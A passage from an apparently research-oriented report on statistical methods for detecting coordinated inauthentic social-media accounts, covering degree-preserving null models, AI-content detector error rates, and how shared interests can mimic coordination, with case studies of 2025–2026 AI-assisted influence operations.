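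Merging posts by meaning can produce coarse groups. Ichikawa and colleagues used embeddings to group 14,481,385 different wordings into 819 topics, or nearly 18,000 wordings per topic on average. They ran the clustering program on a sample of 1.2 million texts, and it found no cluster for 57.7% of them. The next step assigned every text to its nearest topic anyway, however distant. They knew this and used the topics only to survey what the accounts wrote about, identifying coordination from repeated wordings instead. Anyone who used such topics as items would be testing whether two accounts had the same interests.

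A tighter cut-off on the distance between posts helps, but no single cut-off separates paraphrases from independent opinions. Two strangers who both think fuel is too expensive can write sentences that are closer together than two versions of the same script.

### What operations left behind in 2026

Ichikawa and colleagues counted a wording as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of those had posted it more than three times. Such wordings made up 96.02% of 515.8 million posts from the Chinese-language accounts they studied. Removing emoji, links and spacing was enough to find them, without comparing meaning. However, the rule has no null model, and in the one month the researchers checked, 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts also met the criterion, compared with 63.0% of the Chinese-language accounts. Some of the Japanese-language accounts may belong to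 networks of their own, and some may just repeat stock phrases.

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 2026) describes campaigns in which AI agents ran the accounts. Agents are programs built on a language model that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Groups in Iran, China and Israel built theirs on Chinese models that anyone can download. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. Frenkel and colleagues nevertheless call the campaigns crude.

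*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, reports that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities and had nearly 80,000 followers. In their comments they tagged journalists and politicians and spread popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party. An analyst can compare the memes and the tagged people even when the wording varies. But they are weak evidence of coordination, because so many other accounts share a popular meme or tag a famous politician that, under the fixed-degree model, substantial overlap is likely even without coordination.

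One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), a co-founder said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, for defensive research and not to influence anyone. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, so merging posts by meaning would have put them in opposite camps. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement. The posts they commented on are the natural items here, because two accounts with opposite opinions and different wording still overlap if they often comment on the same posts.

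The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, would leave much less. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who did not know whom they worked for. These employees wrote much of the centre's material, and the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets.

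Neither design needs many accounts to share the same items, so an account-item network would contain little trace of either unless several accounts passed on the forgeries or linked to the articles. The Iranian operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. A model can word each comment differently, so an analyst would have to look at where the comments appeared.

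Other cases suggest that this is worth doing. OpenAI found that an earlier operation, which it called High Five, had posted thousands of generated comments, and that its TikTok comments clustered around five channels the operation itself ran. For an operation it called Sneer Review, OpenAI published a screenshot of a TikTok post on which a single network had generated the channel's name, the subtitles and every visible comment. Text matching could miss both operations, but they can be detected by looking at which channels or posts the accounts commented on.

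### Are tests of shared posts obsolete?

One view is that these tests no longer work because AI can generate varied posts. The tools to do this certainly exist. Meta reported in August 2026 that AI is now part of automated systems that create, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University, quoted by The Jerusalem Post from the Times investigation, expects agent-led campaigns to become more common and notes that agents can blend in and look more like human users. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, though whether they change public opinion remains an open question.

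The other view is that an operation exists to make something more visible, and can do so only by pointing many accounts at the same thing. Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, describes a fake think tank whose operators used social media to direct people to it. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports on 200,000 accounts, 200 of which posted against AI and amplified genuine American users. OpenAI said that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

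The second view is right about amplification, but the tests' power also depends on how popular the target is. Suppose each of the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example comments on 20 channels instead of sharing 20 items. If the operator's 50 accounts all comment on five channels where nobody else does, the probability that any two of them overlap on all five by chance is around 10⁻²³. If they instead comment on five news channels where half of all accounts also comment, the probability is about one in a thousand, so about 50,000 of the 50 million pairs would overlap this much by chance. Rewriting the comments with AI changes neither probability. The tests therefore keep their power against an operation that promotes its own obscure channels, but lose most of it against one that comments on popular channels.

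The published cases also can't show how common each kind is. Ichikawa and colleagues selected accounts because they repeated wordings, so their data can't include an operation that never repeats itself. OpenAI's cases are better evidence because the company can see what its users ask for and doesn't have to find overlaps on social media. But AI companies can't see what operators do when they download a model and run it privately, as the groups in the Times investigation did. These operators may also be the most capable of varying what they post.

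Matches on targets and images need the same caution as matches on text. In a 2026 case, OpenAI noticed that an X account in one Chinese operation had posted images that accounts from an earlier operation had also shared. OpenAI thought the overlap strengthened the impression of a link but was not enough to establish one.

Investigators should test several kinds of item separately: cleaned text, links, images, and the accounts or posts that people reposted or commented on. Matching by meaning is better kept for narrow messages that few outsiders would come up with. Analysts should settle the definitions and distance cut-offs on other data before looking at the suspects. Otherwise it is easy to loosen a cut-off until the suspects overlap, which makes the p-values meaningless. Applying six definitions to 50 million pairs takes 300 million tests, which lowers the Bonferroni cut-off from one in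 a billion to about one in six billion. The p-value for the five obscure channels, around 10⁻²³, is still far below that.

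## Do suspected accounts share AI-generated content more than chance?

After deciding what counts as one item, an analyst can use a detector to label each item as AI-generated or not, then count the suspected accounts' shares of AI-generated items. Whether that count is higher than chance depends on what the null model shuffles. Shuffling shares treats each share as a separate choice, which is wrong for a coordinated group. Shuffling the labels among items instead allows for coordination but can miss a campaign built around one fake image. Detector errors can create or hide a difference under either model. Several studies have measured how much AI-generated content suspicious accounts post, but no published study appears to have compared that amount with a degree-preserving null model.

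### The AI count

The test statistic, called the AI count, is the number of shares that link a suspected account to an item labelled AI-generated. In the account-item table, it is the number of 1s where the suspected accounts' rows meet the labelled items' columns.

Overlap compares the items two accounts shared, whether or not those items are labelled AI-generated. The AI count is for a whole group and doesn't depend on its members sharing the same items, so 100 accounts that each share a different AI-generated picture have an AI count of 100, but every pair has an overlap of 0. A large network can also coordinate without sophisticated use of AI. Researchers expected generative AI to make coordinated accounts more personalised and convincing, but Ichikawa and colleagues describe what they found on X as crude automation.

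Take the earlier data of 9,950 accounts with 20 shares each, 199,000 shares in all, and suppose that 12% of the shares, or 23,880, go to AI-labelled items. The suspects are 100 accounts with 2,000 shares between them. Shuffling the shares deals 2,000 of the 199,000 to the suspects at random, so the expected AI count is

2,000 × 23,880 / 199,000 = 240

The count follows the same hypergeometric distribution as an overlap under the account-only model, with the AI shares as the marked cards. Its standard deviation is

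√(2,000 × 0.12 × 0.88 × 197,000 / 198,999) ≈ 14.5

If the suspects' observed AI count is 360, it is more than eight standard deviations above the mean, and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁴.

Checkerboard swaps, which never give an account the same post twice, produce the same mean in this example and a slightly lower standard deviation of about 14. The difference grows when some accounts are extremely busy, because those accounts can still share a viral post only once.

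Item popularity matters less here than it does for overlaps, because the expected AI count rises in proportion to an item's number of sharers, not the square of that number. Ignoring it can still make an ordinary group appear to share more AI content than chance. If AI images were 5% of the items but drew 12% of the shares, the account-only model would expect 100 AI shares from a group with 2,000 shares in total. An ordinary group would have about 240, which would appear to be 14 standard deviations above chance.

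The group needs one test instead of 50 million, so 1,000 random tables are enough for a p-value as low as 0.001. This holds only if the analyst chose the group before looking at the labels. Trying many groups, or dropping members until the count stands out, requires a much stricter cut-off.

### Shuffling labels instead of shares

Suppose one operator runs all 100 accounts and has each of them repost the same 20 viral posts, chosen without regard to whether they are AI-generated. The operator made 20 choices, but the share shuffle treats them as 2,000. At a rate of 12%, the operator would pick 2.4 AI-generated posts on average, but the actual number must be whole. Two such posts give an AI count of 200, nearly three standard deviations below the mean of 240, and three give 300, about four above. Every possible outcome therefore looks non-random, and in about 44% of cases the group appears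 to favour AI content.

The alternative null model keeps every share fixed and shuffles the AI labels among items of similar popularity. The earlier data has 100 viral posts with 1,000 sharers each and 9,900 ordinary posts with 10 each. Suppose 12 viral posts and 1,188 ordinary ones carry the AI label, which again adds up to 23,880 shares. Each shuffle randomly assigns the AI label to 12 viral and 1,188 ordinary posts, then recounts the suspected accounts' AI shares. The expected count is still 240, but the p-values can be very different.

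| How the 100 suspected accounts behaved | AI count | p-value, shares shuffled | p-value, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose AI posts a third more often than others did, across many posts | 320 | Below 1 in 10 million | Below 1 in a million |
| All shared one viral AI image and otherwise behaved like everyone else | 320 | Below 1 in 10 million | About 0.06 |
| All shared the same 20 viral posts, 3 of them AI-generated | 300 | About 0.00003 | About 0.45 |

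In the middle row, the single image contributes 100 AI shares, where chance would give about 10, and the other 1,900 shares contribute about 220. When the analyst shuffles the labels, that image gets an AI label 12% of the time, which raises the count from about 230 to about 320. Roughly half of the shuffles that label the image as AI, or 6% of all shuffles, reach the observed value. Calculating the p-value from the standard deviation (about 32) would give 0.007, which is wrong because the shuffled counts form two separate peaks.

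The share shuffle tests whether these accounts, taken as individuals, shared more AI-generated posts than independent accounts with the same activity would have, and they did in all three rows. The label shuffle tests whether the group favours posts because they are AI-generated, or at least favours that kind of post in general, and only the top row supports such a preference.

This makes the label shuffle a poor way to investigate one harmful forgery. A fake photograph of an explosion can do more damage than a large amount of AI art, but it is one item with one label, and a single item can reach significance in a label shuffle only if AI items are rare. An investigator should instead look at who shared the photograph and whether those accounts also overlap in other ways.

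Matching on total popularity can make the test miss excess sharing of AI images. Suppose the 100 accounts push 20 of the operator's own AI images, and ten outsiders share each one. Each image then has 110 sharers, and nothing else in the data has a similar number. The matched set contains only the operator's images, so every shuffle returns the same labels and the p-value is 1. Matching on popularity among the other accounts avoids this, because the images are then grouped with the 9,900 posts that have ten sharers. Near-identical copies of one picture also have to count as one item, because otherwise the test would count the operator's single choice many times.

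Finally, one account can produce a whole group's result. Suppose one of the 100 suspects posted 150 times, always an AI-generated picture. The other 99 have 210 AI shares out of 1,850, fewer than the 222 expected by chance, but the group's count is still 360. Recalculating the result without each member in turn reveals this.

### What detector errors do to the count

Let s be the detection rate, the fraction of AI-generated items that the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate, the fraction of human-made items that it flags. If a fraction t of a group's shares really go to AI-generated items, the detector flags st of them correctly and f(1 − t) wrongly, so

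observed rate = f + (s − f) × t

| | True rate | s | f | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts | 12% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Suspects, same errors | 30% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 27.5% |
| Suspects, more false positives | 12% | 0.8 | 0.10 | 18.4% |
| Suspects, harder to detect | 30% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 12.5% |

When the error rates are the same for everyone, the gap between the groups shrinks, here from 18 points to 13.5, and the only harm is that the tests become more conservative. When the error rates differ, the result can be badly wrong. If suspects had the same true rate as everyone else but twice the false positive rate, their AI count would be 368, more than five standard deviations above the roughly 281 expected under the share shuffle. Shuffling labels doesn't correct this, because both null models take the labels as given.

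Errors can also hide a real difference, as in the bottom row, where the suspected accounts appear to use AI slightly less than other accounts. An operator can easily cause such errors by fine-tuning a language model on human posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that these models write social media text that is closer to human writing than the output of the unmodified models. Text that an amateur pastes from a chatbot is easier to detect.

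Because the detector labels posts rather than shares, each error also mislabels every share of that post. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag about four of the 88 human-made viral posts, each with 1,000 shares. If all 100 suspects reposted one of those four, that single error would add 100 false AI shares to their total.

### How often detectors err on social media

The 12% figure in the example comes from *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (X. Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which collected 24.7 million posts and 2.5 million images about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 12.33% of the images as AI-generated, and a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older language model, classified 1.37% of the texts that way. Each model had an F1 score of 0.96 in validation, where F1 combines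 precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Under this formula, the observed rate of 1.37% for text is consistent with very different true rates. The observed rate can't be lower than f for any detector better than guessing, so the false-positive rate on these posts was at most 1.37%, which is excellent. But if s was 0.9, the true rate was 1.5% with f at zero and only 0.4% with f at 1%.

The image detector's validation was easier than its real task. Its AI-generated test pictures came from a Reddit forum for DALL-E images, Midjourney's website, and a collection of older synthetic images from Twitter, while pictures on X have often been cropped, screenshotted and compressed. GPT-4o also gave no usable answer for 9.5% of the real images, some because of their sensitive content. If suspected accounts post more sensitive images, the missing labels distort the comparison.

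*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that human checks of 2,000 images in Chen and colleagues' work gave a false-positive rate of 6.5% and a false-negative rate of 1.6%. If 6.5% is the share of human-made images that GPT-4o wrongly flagged, the formula lowers the 12.33% to about 6%. If it is the share of flagged images that were human-made, the 12.33% falls only to about 11.5%.

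Gueorguieva and colleagues also ran a newer, smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 of the same images, half of which had an AI label. The two sets of labels agreed on 78.3% of the images. The newer model missed labelled AI images in 16.5% of the 340 cases and wrongly flagged others in 5.2%. Since each half contained 170 images, its detection rate was about 67% and its false-positive rate about 10%. They considered it an advantage that the model erred towards missing AI images, which is reasonable when estimating a lower bound. It's less reassuring when comparing two groups, because the model may miss AI images at a different rate in each.

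Short texts are even harder to classify. Pangram, the commercial text detector that Gueorguieva and colleagues used, needs at least 70 tokens (words or pieces of words). In English, that is roughly 280 characters, the limit for an unpaid account's post on X, so the detector has to skip most ordinary posts. Gueorguieva and colleagues advise caution even with the remaining posts in their study, which averaged 125 tokens. A test that uses such labels compares only the long posts of each group.

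The most useful error rates for coordinated accounts come from *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on posts from X, then tested it on each platform with 500 old human texts and 500 imitations written by two language models. They published precision and recall, which is the detection rate s. Because the tests used equal numbers of human and AI texts, the false positive rate f is s × (1 − precision) / precision.

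| Platform | Detection rate | Precision on the test set | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| X | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Telegram | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.025 |

The same detector produces about four times as many false positives on Facebook as on Telegram. Its precision on a test set that is half AI-generated is also a poor guide to its precision on a platform where AI text is scarce. If 1.4% of posts on X were AI-generated, then at these error rates only about one in nine flagged posts would actually be AI-generated.

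Professional fact-checkers are also often unsure whether AI was involved. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 fact checks in which the British charity Full Fact raised the possibility of AI involvement. Full Fact stated unequivocally in only 33 of them that AI had played a part, and called it almost certain in another 13. An analyst who uses human verdicts as ground truth may therefore have to exclude most cases of suspected AI use.

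### A few accounts behind most AI posts

Chen and colleagues also found that about 3% of text sharers accounted for 80% of the AI-generated texts, and about 10% of image sharers accounted for 80% of the AI-generated images. These percentages could be mistaken for evidence of a small, busy operation.

The 3% and 10% must be percentages of everyone who posted text or images, not only of those who posted AI-generated content. About 171,000 accounts posted a total of about 339,000 AI-generated texts. If 3% of those accounts had posted 80% of the texts, the other 166,000 would have posted only 68,000 between them, fewer than one each. The 3% is therefore about 93,000 of 3.1 million accounts, which is more than half of the accounts that posted any AI-generated text. For images, the 10% is about 43% of the accounts that posted any AI-generated images.

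Some of this concentration is inevitable, since there are nine times as many accounts as AI texts and most accounts have none. If all 3.1 million accounts were equally active and the AI texts were scattered among them at random, about 8% of accounts would still hold 80% of the texts. The observed 3% is lower, but activity on X is very uneven, and busy accounts would collect more AI texts even without preferring them. Chen and colleagues made no degree-preserving comparison, so their figures don't show whether AI content is more concentrated than posting in general. Shuffling the AI labels among posts and recalculating the top 3%'s share would test this.

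Chen and colleagues found that the most influential sharers of AI content, the "superspreaders", scored higher on a measure of automated behaviour than others who shared it. The scores had two peaks, one in the range typical of bots, and they suggest that some of these accounts may be coordinated. They left testing for coordination to future work, and could only score accounts created before May 2023.

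Knowing which accounts post most of the AI content helps a platform label it, but doesn't show whether a hidden operator controls those accounts. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) annotated the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Accounts that specialise in mass-producing AI content had made over 80% of the AI imagery in the TikTok results. Part of that share follows from the definition, since the category consists of accounts that post mainly AI content. Such an account can belong to one person working alone for advertising income.

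### Coordinated groups and the missing baseline

The stronger design starts with a group that looks coordinated for reasons unrelated to AI, then measures its AI content. Luceri and colleagues did this with 1.35 million TikTok videos about the US election from August to October 2024. They searched for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order and found 68 in August whose usernames all began with one presidential candidate's name and whose videos all carried the same watermark. More than a third of the group's videos had synthetic voices. To confirm this, the researchers turned each video's audio into a spectrogram, a map of its frequencies over time, and sorted similar spectrograms into nine clusters, each with its own type of artificial voice.

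That is convincing evidence that the group used AI voices, and the usernames and watermark are good evidence of common control. But it doesn't show that the group used AI voices more than chance, because the study gives no rate for other accounts. TikTok has its own text-to-speech feature, so innocent creators use synthetic voices too. A third would be far above chance if 5% of comparable videos had them, but close to chance if 30% did. Luceri and colleagues also selected the group by keeping the accounts with the highest centrality in a similarity network, not with a degree-preserving test. Many of the videos were copies of one another, so a share shuffle would count one decision about a voiceover dozens of times.

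A second cluster from September posted speech that resembled a candidate's voice. The researchers compared 426 of its clips with 3,268 verified recordings, using a model that represents each voice as a list of numbers, and the two sets were clearly separate. Differences in background sound and compression could explain part of the separation, but human annotators reached the same conclusion. The missing baseline matters less here because impersonating a candidate is deceptive however many other accounts do it.

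Cinus and colleagues come closest to the full comparison. They identified coordinated accounts on three platforms in May and June 2024 from shared links and similar texts, then compared the AI-generated share of their posts with that of other accounts. The share was higher among the coordinated accounts on Telegram (233 accounts), lower on Facebook (25) and about the same on X (764).

The Facebook result is weak evidence about covert operations, because at least 16 of the 25 accounts belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network, and the detector has its highest false-positive rate on that platform. The Telegram result is more interesting, since the detector has its lowest false-positive rate there. But the study compared plain proportions, with no null model for activity, popularity or repeated texts. One of its two methods for finding coordinated accounts was to look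 for nearly identical messages, so a single AI-generated text copied across a group could raise the group's rate considerably. Cinus and colleagues themselves call for statistical models that test whether coordination signals are significant.

### Adding up weak signals

A detector that is unreliable on a single post may still be reliable across many. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues found in *Lost in Transformation* that imperfect classifiers can detect campaigns if enough artificial content appears at once. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) extends this idea to what he calls artificial micro-campaigns. He inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts, compared several detectors, and added up their classifications by user, time window and topic. RoBERTa was the best of the detectors. The method clearly recovered the planted campaigns. In posts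 about the 2024 US election, it found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate and its errors on different posts are independent, a human author of 20 posts would get ten or more flags about once in a hundred million cases. But one person's posts have a style in common, so the errors can be correlated. If someone's formal English gives each of their posts a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged, that person gets ten or more flags more often than not. Errors can also be correlated within a topic full of press releases, or within a time window in which thousands of people quote one official statement.

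Planted campaigns can't show how common such cases are, because the researcher knows which messages came from GPT only in the planted data. Grimme's abstract describes aggregation and tests on artificial campaigns, but no comparison with reshuffled shares. A burst of flagged posts from a set of users is therefore a reason to investigate them, but how large a burst to expect from their activity alone is still an open question.

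### The study still to be done

The full test would combine existing methods. An analyst would pick suspected accounts by how much their links or reposts overlap in one month, label the items that they and everyone else shared in the next month as AI-generated or not, and then run both shuffles. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. One obstacle is that most of Twitter's published lists of accounts from information operations date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are of little use for studying AI-generated posts.

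Measuring the detector's errors separately for suspected accounts and other accounts is harder. To estimate a false-positive rate of around 7% to within two percentage points, the analyst needs about 600 human-made items from each group. For ordinary accounts, the analyst can use posts from before 2022, when almost nobody wrote posts with a language model. Suspected accounts are often too new to have posts that old, and the analyst can't assume that their recent posts are human-made, because the test is meant to determine that.

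## Can shared interest produce the same result?

Yes, shared interest can produce the same result. Every test described so far compares the real table with shuffled ones in which any account could have shared any post. Real users choose from a much narrower range, because they read only some languages, support one party or band, sleep for part of the day, and see what a recommendation feed picks for them. Two strangers with the same habits can therefore share far more of the same posts than a degree-preserving null model predicts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls this organic synchronisation. An analyst can allow for it by restricting the shuffle or comparing suspects with similar accounts, but either method can also hide a real operation.

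### Two hundred Welsh speakers

Suppose 10,000 accounts share 20 posts each, and each of 10,000 posts has 20 sharers. Of these accounts, 200 post in Welsh and share only the 200 Welsh posts, while the other 9,800 share only the 9,800 English posts. Nobody coordinates, and within each language everyone picks posts at random.

All the accounts have the same activity, so the fixed-degree model gives every pair the same expected overlap, 0.038. The true average for two Welsh accounts is 1.91, because each of the 200 Welsh posts links 190 pairs of accounts, which produces 38,000 overlaps among 19,900 pairs.

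Under the fixed-degree model, an overlap of five posts has a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion, which is below the one-in-a-billion cut-off for 50 million pairs. But about 2.9% of Welsh pairs overlap that much by chance. The test would flag about 570 of them, or nearly six links per account, so almost all the Welsh speakers would appear in one dense cluster. It would probably flag no pairs among the 9,800 English speakers.

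The null model underestimates expected overlap more for smaller communities. If two languages each had half the accounts, the expected overlap would be too low by a factor of two. For a community that makes up 2% of the accounts, it is too low by a factor of 50. The error is therefore largest for small language groups, niche fandoms and local activist groups, which are about the same size as many coordinated operations.

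Feeds have a similar effect. If a feed shows two like-minded users the same 100 posts and each reposts ten at random, they will have one post in common on average. If they chose from 10,000 posts, the average would be 0.01. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey, notes that recommendation engines affect both what users see and how they align their behaviour. Researchers can usually identify an account's language, but they rarely know which posts its feed displayed.

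### The same test as a map of politics

Some researchers run these tests to find shared interests. Becatti, Caldarelli and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting significant signal of news consumption from social networks*, applied the soft-degree model to about a million tweets from the 2018 Italian election. They compared verified accounts, whose owners' identities Twitter had confirmed, and linked two of them if unusually many ordinary users had retweeted both. In the table, politicians and newspapers therefore replace accounts, and their retweeters replace posts. Three of the four main groups matched the Five Star Movement, the right-wing parties and the centre-left around the Democratic Party. The fourth consisted mostly of news media.

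A significant link here means a common audience. *Bow-Tie Structures of Twitter Discursive Communities* (Mattei, Pratelli and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to eight Twitter datasets and concludes that two linked accounts probably share similar content and opinions. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (Maggioni, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Italian tweets about Covid-19 and defines the resulting groups as forming organically around shared values and ideology. *Leveraging content producer networks and user perception to detect online discursive communities* (Caldarelli, 2026) reports that one variant recovers political parties and another recovers coalitions. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to link whole forums, finding communities with unusually many users in common on Reddit and on Moltbook, a social network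 for AI agents.

The studies of politicians and newspapers don't test the retweeters themselves. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi, 2023) comes closer, because its table has ordinary users as rows and web links as columns. It uses 1.87 million Italian tweets about Covid-19 vaccination from September 2021. Of roughly 33,000 users who had posted a link, 566 had significantly more links in common with some other user than the soft-degree model predicted. All but one belonged to the political community that formed around the right-wing parties Brothers of Italy and the League.

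Pratelli and colleagues interpret a significant overlap as a shared "information diet". An investigator looking for an information operation could have run the same test on the same data and reported a network of 566 coordinated accounts, many of them spreading anti-vaccine stories. The test can't distinguish between these interpretations. In June 2023, almost two years later, Pratelli and colleagues rechecked the ten most-followed accounts in one group. Nine were still posting, mostly against vaccines, migrants or the government, and Twitter had suspended the tenth. This persistence is consistent with sincere belief, but a patient operator could also have kept the accounts active.

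### Fans, voters and campaigners

Axelrod and Paolillo (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, which analysed 1,663,946 retweets by 73,097 accounts from the week of the election. They paired each account with its three most similar neighbours and measured each pair's similarity with φ, a correlation between the two accounts' yes-or-no records of retweeting each tweet. A significance cut-off of 0.0001, with a Bonferroni correction for 109,118 comparisons, would have flagged almost every account.

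Shared interest only partly explains why so many pairs exceeded chance. Axelrod and Paolillo had already selected the most similar pairs, so a test that assumes independent accounts was bound to reject chance for most of them. The usual reference values for φ also treat every tweet as equally likely to be shared, as the account-only model does. Axelrod and Paolillo's result is therefore strong evidence against the simple test, but it doesn't show that a fixed-degree test would have flagged as many accounts.

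The values of φ formed two peaks, and the researchers kept only pairs in the upper peak, where φ was about 0.67 or more. This left 2,275 candidates for coordination.

| Cluster | Accounts | Candidates | What the candidates mostly promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-pop fans | 9,652 | 1,212 | The band BTS in two music awards |
| Political right | 20,965 | 424 | Republicans, and claims of voter fraud |
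| Political left, first cluster | 12,764 | 381 | Taylor Swift in the American Music Awards |
| Political left, second cluster | 29,278 | 258 | Turnout for Democrats |

More than half of the candidate coordinated accounts in a dataset about an election were K-pop fans. They were voting in awards that counted votes cast on Twitter, so fans openly asked each other for set numbers of retweets and replies. The K-pop candidates behaved much like other fans but were more in sync. Axelrod and Paolillo suspect that some accounts were trying to game the vote, but retweets alone can't show who ran them. Comparing texts would not have settled this either, because Taylor Swift's fans wrote "Vote Red" about her album *Red* and Republicans used the same phrase about their party.

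A much stricter cut-off does not remove the problem. Elmas and colleagues kept only the top 0.001% of similarities in tweets about the Israel-Hamas war and still found 11 groups. One mostly retweeted accounts belonging to the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community with a press office in Britain. Another retweeted Islamic greetings from a Pakistani religious organisation, and a third pasted an appeal for Starlink internet access in Gaza. Elmas and colleagues consider these three groups, and the one that promoted the Quaker ceasefire petition, consistent with open organising.

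Elmas and colleagues consider four other groups more suggestive of inauthentic activity. The largest group mostly amplified accounts associated with Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader at the time. Another amplified an Indian fact-checking organisation, mixing real corrections with false ones. The researchers say that confirming any of this would take evidence about the accounts themselves.

Elmas and colleagues also checked 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted. Twelve were misleading, and these came from only three groups. Six concerned an explosion at a Gaza hospital, five accused Al Jazeera of staging footage, and one falsely reported that an abducted woman was alive. To test whether this concentration could arise by chance, they shuffled the labels among the 191 posts, much like the label shuffle for AI content. The misleading posts were as concentrated in only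 3.9% of shuffles.

The p-value of 0.039 is calculated as if the 12 posts were independent, but they make only three claims. If each claim circulates in one group, the posts can't reach more than three groups, so the evidence for concentration is weaker than the p-value suggests. The count of three groups covers only retweeted posts, so it leaves out a group that pasted the hospital claim as its own text. Still, only a minority of the groups spread misleading claims, so a platform that removed all 11 groups would also have removed a good deal of ordinary political speech.

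### Shuffling within a community

A finer null model keeps the language, political camp or fandom of each account in place. The procedure adds two steps to the fixed-degree test:

1. Give each account a community label, using evidence other than the shares under test.
2. Split the table into one block of rows per community.
3. Run checkerboard swaps or Curveball trades separately inside each block, so that an account can exchange posts only with members of its own community.
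4. Put the blocks back together and record every pair's overlap.
5. Repeat, and calculate p-values as before.

This keeps each account's activity and each post's popularity within every community. A post that 900 English speakers and 100 Welsh speakers shared still has 900 English-speaking and 100 Welsh-speaking sharers after every shuffle. Each block is an ordinary table without barred cells, so Ryser's theorem still guarantees that swaps can reach every arrangement. For two members of one community, with activities r and s, the earlier formula for the expected overlap becomes

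rs × (sum of g(g − 1) over all items) / G²

where g is the number of an item's sharers inside the community and G is the community's total number of shares. For the Welsh speakers this gives 400 × 200 × 380 / 4,000², or 1.9.

| | All accounts shuffled together | Shuffled within each language |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overlap of two Welsh accounts | 0.038 | 1.91 |
| P-value of five posts in common | 2 in 10 billion | 0.029 |
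| Posts in common needed to pass the cut-off | 5 | About 13 |
| Ordinary Welsh pairs flagged | About 570 | Almost certainly none |

The restricted test can still find an operation inside the community. If 20 of the 200 Welsh accounts are fake and all share the same 15 posts, each pair of them has at least 15 posts in common, which is enough for the test to flag the pair.

But suppose that all 200 accounts are fake, and a single operator has each share 20 posts picked at random from a list of 200 that nobody else shares. The table is then identical to the one that independent Welsh speakers produced, so no p-value computed from it can distinguish the two groups. Shuffling all the accounts together flags both groups, and shuffling within the group clears both. An analyst who treats the 200 accounts as a legitimate community has in effect already decided the matter.

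The restricted shuffle is most likely to miss an operation when the analyst finds the communities by clustering the same shares. An operation's accounts overlap heavily, so a clustering program is likely to put them in a community of their own. The shuffle will then reproduce their overlap, making it look normal. Language, location or an earlier month's follower lists are safer ways to define communities, but even these can fail if the operator created the accounts to look like one community.

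Another approach is to restrict the soft-degree model so that it rules out impossible shares. Neal and Neal (2023), in *Stochastic Degree Sequence Model with Edge Constraints (SDSM-EC) for Backbone Extraction*, estimate the remaining probabilities with a logistic regression fitted only to the permitted cells. Their invented example has Harvard students who join only Harvard clubs and Yale students who join only Yale clubs. The ordinary soft-degree model links students within each university. If university rules bar students from the other university's clubs, the restricted model finds no significant links.

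They also tried it on 1,829 observations of 53 preschool children at play. The three-year-olds and four-year-olds had separate classrooms, and some children attended only in the morning or only in the afternoon. Excluding the combinations this made impossible reduced the number of significant links between children from 153 to 85.

In the university example, the choice depends on whether students could have joined either university's clubs. If they could, the separation shows a preference and the links are informative; otherwise, the links only reflect the rules. Online, the answer is rarely so clear, because most Welsh speakers also read English. Barring Welsh speakers from every English post would overstate the separation, whereas shuffling links within each language keeps whatever mixing the data contain.

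The shuffle can also be restricted by time, so that it exchanges two shares only if they happened on the same day, or within the same few hours. This preserves each account's activity and each post's popularity in every window. If the 200 accounts were night-shift workers who shared posts while the other 9,800 slept, this restriction would clear them, just as the language restriction cleared the Welsh speakers. It would also clear 200 fake accounts whose operators all work the same office hours.

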